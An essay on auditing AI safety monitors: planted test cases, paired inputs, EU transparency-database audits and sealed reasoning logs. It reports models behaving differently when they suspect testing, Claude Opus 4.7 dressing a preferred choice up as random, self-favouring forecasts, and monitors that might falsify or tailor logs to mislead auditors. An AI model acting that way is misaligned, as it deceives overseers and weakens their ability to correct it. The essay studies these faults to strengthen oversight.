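| Rate of wrong "allow" verdicts when unrecognised | None recognised | Half recognised | 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

No number of planted cases is enough to audit a monitor that recognises them all, because models can behave differently when they think somebody is testing them. When Betley and colleagues added a note before the giraffe question and others like it, saying that this was an evaluation, the model's bias fell on average. Without such a note, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it suspected a test in only about 5% of its unedited reasoning, but a model may react to a suspicion that it doesn't write down. The company can make planted cases harder to recognise by copying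 real actions, changing one detail and sending them through the usual queue at ordinary times. It must also make sure that planted actions never run, even if the monitor allows them.

### Audits for cases with no agreed answer

Planted cases need a known answer, so they can't be used to check the verdict on the driver's message. Paired inputs can, because the auditor only has to decide which details shouldn't affect the verdict. The company could give the monitor two copies of the case that differ in one respect, such as whether the driver complained about his hours last month. If the complaint changes the verdict, the auditor has found a fault without needing to know which verdict is right.

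Monitors vary from run to run, so one pair proves little. Betley and colleagues run each version many times and estimate the share of biased answers as

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is how often the suspect outcome occurs in the baseline version and p₁ is how often it occurs in the other. Suppose the monitor lets the agent expose the driver in 40% of runs when he has never complained and in 55% when he has. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.60, so about a quarter of the verdicts in the second version followed from the complaint. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the company would need roughly 170 runs of each version.

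The method shows that a bias exists but not which verdicts it affected. A driver who complained would learn that the monitor is biased against people like him, which is a good reason to review his case, but he couldn't prove that the bias changed his verdict. The auditor also has to think of the right feature to vary, and it must be one that shouldn't affect the answer. When a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, some models took the question to be partly about that company, which could justify different answers for different companies.

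An auditor can measure how stable a verdict is by running exactly the same case repeatedly. If the monitor escalates the driver's message in 55 of 100 runs and allows it in 45, the verdict he received was close to a coin toss, and he could reasonably ask for a person to decide. Stability doesn't show that a verdict is fair, since a monitor with a firm prejudice would give the same answer every time. Both methods require the company to keep the exact input and have access to the same version of the model, which a supplier may withdraw.

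The company can compare the monitor with a second one, built on an unrelated model, on every live case. If the two disagree on 2% of the company's actions, a panel has 200 to look at each day. In each of these cases one monitor is probably wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. The method works best for biases that differ between developers. When users mentioned an investment in an AI company, Claude models gave more favourable forecasts for Anthropic, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The method works badly for biases that models share. Every model that Betley and colleagues tested with the donation bet leaned toward the good cause, so two of them could agree on a skewed estimate and the comparison would miss it. The panel therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases on which the monitors agree.

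### Billions of moderation decisions in fixed categories

The European Union has run something like a verdict log since 2023. Under Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or restricts an account must give the person affected a clear and specific statement of reasons. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send these statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more. The database now holds more than 4.7 billion statements, according to Brandes. The statements record decisions by companies, made by people and software in varying proportions, so they are only an analogy for an AI monitor's verdicts.

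Each statement has to fit a form with 35 fields. The main field is a category chosen from a list of 17, which can carry at most about 4.1 bits of information. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) found in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the categories overlap. "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", for example, covers nudity and goods that a platform doesn't allow, which other categories also largely cover. Because this category fits anything that a platform's terms prohibit, a platform can often choose between two true labels, and the form gives no rule for choosing between them. Ranucci and colleagues also cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law.

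The first large audit covered all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, could measure how many decisions each platform reported, how quickly it acted and how much automation it declared. They could also detect contradictions between a platform's disclosures. X declared no automation in any of its statements, but in its transparency report for an overlapping period it attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means. They could not establish whether two platforms that used different categories had removed different things or had labelled the same things differently. They left the free-text fields out of the analysis because a sample suggested that the text would not help answer their questions.

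More data did not solve this problem. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections, when platforms had said they would take extra precautions. The researchers found no meaningful change in moderation, and could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or had made changes that the form did not show.

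In July 2025 the EU standardised the platforms' own transparency reports, which made it easier to check them against the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for the second half of that year, using 630 million statements. The two sources should give similar counts of the same actions.

| Platform and type of action | In the database | In the platform's report |
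|---|---|---|
| Facebook, own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| LinkedIn, own initiative | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube (without ads), own initiative | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, after a notice of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X, after a notice of illegal content | none | 388,095 |

An auditor with only one of these columns would have had no reason to doubt it. Comparing the two revealed a mismatch, but the platforms had written both columns, and a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. The haulage company could set up a stronger check by having separate software count the actions that ran and compare the total with the number the monitor allowed.

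None of these audits could establish whether a particular removal was justified, because the database omits the removed content to protect privacy. A company auditing its own monitor can avoid this problem by storing the driver's message with the verdict. A panel can then judge the case for itself, even though the monitor gave no reasons.

The form also has fields for free text, including one for why the content broke the rule. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms to see how they used these fields. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. The public form has no field for where the user can appeal, which the law requires in the notice sent to the user, and none of the 25 statements included this information. The sample is small, and a language model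 did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

Making the haulage monitor fill in a "reason" field would therefore not guarantee a usable reason. Its entries would probably fail differently from the platforms'. A company processing millions of posts saves effort by pasting in stock text, but a language model can easily write a specific and plausible paragraph about every case. An auditor can see at once that "VIDE" explains nothing, but may not notice that a well-written reason is false.

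### What a sealed log restores

A sealed log is a compromise between a free-text report and a bare verdict. The recipient sees only the verdict, but an auditor can later read the monitor's written reasoning, either as part of a random sample or after an appeal.

The log gives the investigator a statement, made at the time of the decision, of which fact and which rule the monitor relied on. The timing matters because anyone can construct a good justification afterwards. Brandes takes this point from administrative law, where American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. If the company asked the monitor a month after the accident why it had blocked the message, the model would write a new explanation, which might be better but need not be connected to the original verdict.

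A sealed log can still contain false records. Brandes wrote a record of a decision on which reviewers had been divided, then falsified it to say that they had agreed. The false version passed all of Brandes's automated checks because nothing in the record could reveal the change. In a second example, the record was accurate but the decision did not follow its own rule, and a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence. A sealed log is therefore good for finding honest mistakes but much less useful for catching a monitor that falsifies its records.

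Auditors can partly make up for this by using the log to choose what to vary in a paired test, which is otherwise the hardest part. Suppose the logged reason for blocking a message is that the driver had asked for confidence. The auditor can delete that request and run the case again many times. If the monitor still blocks the message just as often, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive.

Comparing many logs can also reveal bias that isn't visible in any one of them. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities and gave them a tool that returned the exact time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 looked at the time, decided that an even number meant the first activity, and so picked the activity it preferred. In another run, where that rule would have selected the other activity, it used a different rule and picked its preferred activity again, though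 the procedure in each log looks fair on its own.

The company has to store the monitor's reasoning as originally written, but suppliers of closed models often release only a summary. With Claude Opus 4.8, Betley and colleagues found that the summaries disclosed the bet more openly than the original reasoning did, probably because they sometimes left out the model's claims to be honest. The company also has to protect the logs from its own staff. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which one respondent described colleagues changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

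Opening logs only on appeal would leave a large gap, because people appeal only against decisions they know about. If the monitor allows the message and the supervisor suspends the driver, the driver has a reason to appeal. If the monitor blocks the message, the people at risk are other road users, who will never hear of the verdict. Random sampling can catch such cases, but an auditor who opens 100 of the day's 10,000 logs has a 1% chance of seeing any particular one. Even the driver may not gain much from an appeal unless the auditor tells him what the log contains.

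### Auditors as an audience

Sealing the log protects the overseer from the monitor's arguments, but the auditors still read them. The auditors are few and have no held actions waiting for an answer, so they can check a claim against the original message before accepting it. But each has more influence than the overseer. If the monitor misleads an auditor, the auditor may certify it for another year or rewrite a sound rule, whereas a misled overseer makes one bad decision about one driver.

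If a monitor can detect that auditors may read its logs, it may also tailor them to that audience. It could take the most care over cases likely to be appealed, and the repeated assurances of honesty in the giraffe experiment are an example of text that might reassure a hurried reader. If the developer then trains the monitor to avoid whatever auditors object to in the logs, the monitor may learn to write logs that auditors like without changing its verdicts. If the company uses another AI model to read the logs, prompt injection becomes a risk again, because the logs may quote text written by an attacker. Logs used to train a new agent could also transmit the monitor's traits much more readily than its scores could.

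Auditors can judge each case before they open the log, just as an overseer can decide provisionally before seeing a score. The company can also measure how much the logs sway auditors by planting cases where the monitor's verdict was wrong. Half the auditors would receive the case and the verdict, and the other half would receive the log too. If auditors without the log uphold 20% of the wrong verdicts and those with it uphold 35%, the monitor's reasoning is making its errors harder to catch. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, even an honest assistant's reasoning and label made its errors harder for fact-checkers to catch.
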